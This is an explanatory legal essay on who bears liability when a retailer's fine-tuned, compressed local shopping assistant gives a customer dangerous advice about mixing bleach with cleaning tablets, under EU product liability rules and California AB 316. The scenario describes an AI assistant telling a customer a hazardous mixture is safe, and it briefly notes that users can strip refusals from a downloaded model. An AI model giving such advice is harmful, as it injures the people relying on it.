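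California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A retailer that fine-tunes a model has modified it, so the law applies to the retailer. The retailer can still dispute that the model caused the harm, that the harm was foreseeable, or how much of the fault was its own.

ChatGPT and Character.AI both run on companies' servers, and a court might treat a local model differently. A file that the customer downloads looks more like an ordinary product, which could help her. But the retailer could point out that it never saw the conversation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar defence in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, where OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning. This defence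 would help the retailer against a claim that it should have stepped in during a conversation, but much less against a claim that it designed the assistant badly.

### Five disputes over the shop's assistant

No court has yet applied the new directive to a fine-tuned model on a customer's device, so the table shows the likely positions under EU law.

| What happened | Retailer | Base-model maker | Browser or runtime supplier | User |
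|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice injures a customer | Main target | Liable only if the base model was defective and no exemption applies | Unlikely to be liable | May get less if she was careless |
| An untested compressed build caused the answer | Main target | Weak case, because the retailer compressed the model | Possibly liable if its software caused the error | May get less if she was careless |
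| A fix existed, but the customer had the old build | Still liable for the old build's defect | Liable only if the base model was defective and no exemption applies | Possibly liable if its fault blocked the update | May get less if she carelessly ignored the fix |
| The customer altered the model | Good defence if the change caused the harm | Good defence | Good defence | Probably bears the loss |
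| A stranger copied and republished it | Unclear if the copy is unchanged, good defence if a change caused the harm | Weak case | Unlikely to be liable | Claims mainly against the stranger |

In the first dispute, a manufacturer can be liable under the directive without having been careless. Whether the assistant's reply counts as a defect has to be inferred, as discussed above. The retailer may argue that the customer should have read the bottle's warning against mixing, and a court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault. But she asked the retailer's own assistant because she was unsure, and it told her that mixing was safe.

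The base-model maker has a better defence, because a general model can give a wrong answer about bleach without being defective. The browser only ran the model. If the retailer had used Gemini Nano through the Prompt API instead, Google would also have supplied the model, and the customer would have a stronger reason to include Google in her claim. The retailer would probably remain liable too. The recitals give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's manufacturer and the app's maker are both liable for defects in the app.

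If compression caused the dangerous answer, the customer doesn't have to prove that the retailer skipped a test, because product liability depends on whether the build was unsafe. The retailer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Courts judge this defence by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the retailer knew, and researchers had already published evidence that quantization can change a model's answers. Finland doesn't allow the defence.

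The missing test matters more in negligence. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a precaution lowers the probability of an injury by P and the injury would cost L, omitting it looks careless when

B < P × L

Suppose testing the build costs $3,000 and lowers the chance of a $400,000 injury from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.015 × $400,000, or $6,000, which is more than the test costs, so the retailer should have run it. Courts use this calculation only as a guide, because nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely.

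A runtime can also change the model's answers. If a bug in LlamaWeb caused the error, the retailer would still be liable for a component it had built into its page, although the open-source exemption might protect LlamaWeb's developers. The browser belongs to the customer, and its maker might be liable for a defect in it, but the retailer should expect customers to use different browsers and test for them.

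The third dispute arises if the customer used build 6 offline after build 7 came out. Releasing a better version doesn't prove the old one was defective, and American courts similarly don't accept a later fix as proof of negligence or a defect. But build 6 gave the dangerous answer from the day of its release, so the retailer can't argue the defect appeared later.

A court may reduce a customer's compensation if she carelessly failed to install an update. This rule hardly fits the shop's case, because its page replaces builds automatically and offline customers may not know that a new one exists. A customer who read the retailer's e-mail about the tablets and still followed the old advice would have a weaker claim. It is unclear whether ignoring such an e-mail counts as refusing an update, but it could be evidence of fault.

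Suppose instead that a customer trains the refusals out of his copy, asks how to make a stronger cleaner, and injures himself. The retailer can argue that the defect didn't exist in the build it supplied and that he caused his own injury. Its defence is weaker if his change had nothing to do with the harm, for example if he removed only a swear-word filter and the unaltered part of the model gave him the advice about loo tablets.

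If a user alters his copy of the model and it injures a flatmate, her claim is mainly against him, under the ordinary rules of negligence. The directive probably doesn't make him a manufacturer, since he wasn't supplying the model commercially. If a defect in the original build also contributed, the retailer can't reduce what it owes the flatmate by blaming him, though it could try to recover part of that amount from him.

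In the fifth dispute, a stranger publishes the retailer's model in his own app. If he does this commercially under his own name, he becomes a manufacturer. If he removed the chemist's table and a customer was hurt as a result, the retailer can argue that his design caused the defect. If he changed nothing, liability is much less clear. The retailer put that build on the market but didn't supply this copy, and the directive doesn't specify how that distinction applies to a file anyone can duplicate.

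If the stranger also uses the retailer's name without permission, that alone shouldn't make the retailer the manufacturer of his app, because the recitals refer to people who put their name on a product or authorise someone else to do so. The injured person may still struggle to get compensation if the stranger is anonymous. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover from anyone else, but the directive doesn't require them to.

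### Who should bear the cost?

There are good reasons to start with the shipping developer, in this case the retailer. It chose to offer advice about dangerous products, decided how the page would check that advice, and benefits from the sales. It is also the only company in the chain that the customer knows. But a small shop can't inspect a base model's training, and if it has neither insurance nor savings, the customer may win in court and still receive nothing. That risk is a reason to require insurance or give the customer someone else to claim from, but it doesn't excuse the retailer from checks it could have made.

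Base-model makers usually have more money than the developers who fine-tune their models, and know more about those models. One improvement by a maker can also protect the customers of thousands of businesses. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and it seems unfair to leave small developers solely responsible for that. Makers can reply that they don't know what each developer will build, and that unlimited liability would discourage them from publishing weights at all.

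A fair compromise would make the maker share the cost when its original model already had the dangerous fault, or when it knew of a weakness and didn't warn developers. The shop would pay for faults that its own training, compression or page introduced. In Europe, the open-source exemption could prevent this split, even when the maker is far richer than the shop.

Responsibility should also shrink when a user alters the model, because the retailer can't supervise a file on someone else's computer. Without some limit, developers would have a reason to keep every model on a server, and customers would lose the privacy of local use. The objection is that developers know how easily users can remove filters, and the states make a similar complaint about weak guardrails in the suits Bernard and Hendrix describe. The best answer is to limit liability only when the alteration caused the harm. A flatmate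 who changed nothing shouldn't lose her claim over a defect that was already in the build.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. The Product Liability Directive already fills much of the gap for the shop's bleach accident. New rules would matter more to people who lose only money or suffer discrimination.

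### The records that would decide a case

If the retailer keeps no conversations, it needs other evidence of what the assistant did.

| Record | What it can help show |
|---|---|
| Each build, its hash, runtime, chat template and settings | Which model the customer had, and what it answers today |
| Test replies from the base model, the fine-tuned model and the compressed build | Where the dangerous answer first appeared |
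| Dated copies of the page, its warnings and the chemist's table | What the customer would have seen |
| Dates of updates, withdrawals and warning e-mails | When a fix became available and how the retailer announced it |
| Customer reports and the retailer's replies | When the retailer learned of the problem |

An expert can use the saved files to repeat the customer's question. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives no dangerous answers in 200 attempts and the compressed build gives 12 in 200. If compression made no difference, the chance that all 12 would come from the compressed build is about 1 in 5,000. This would be strong evidence that the retailer's compression caused the problem. The evidence wouldn't help the retailer against the customer, and it would make it very hard for the retailer to pass the cost on to the base-model maker.

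Good records can also hurt the retailer. A test report that shows the dangerous answer a month before the accident would be strong evidence of negligence. Not testing is still worse, because ignorance is no defence to a product liability claim and the tests could have prevented the injury. Reed Smith adds that many EU countries give no legal privilege to messages from in-house lawyers, so an internal discussion of the fault may also reach the court.

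The customer generally has three years to start a product liability claim, counted from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The retailer should therefore keep its technical records for at least ten years. Storing a new 1.1 GB build every week for ten years would take about 570 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Customer reports contain personal data, so the retailer should keep them only as long as it can justify.
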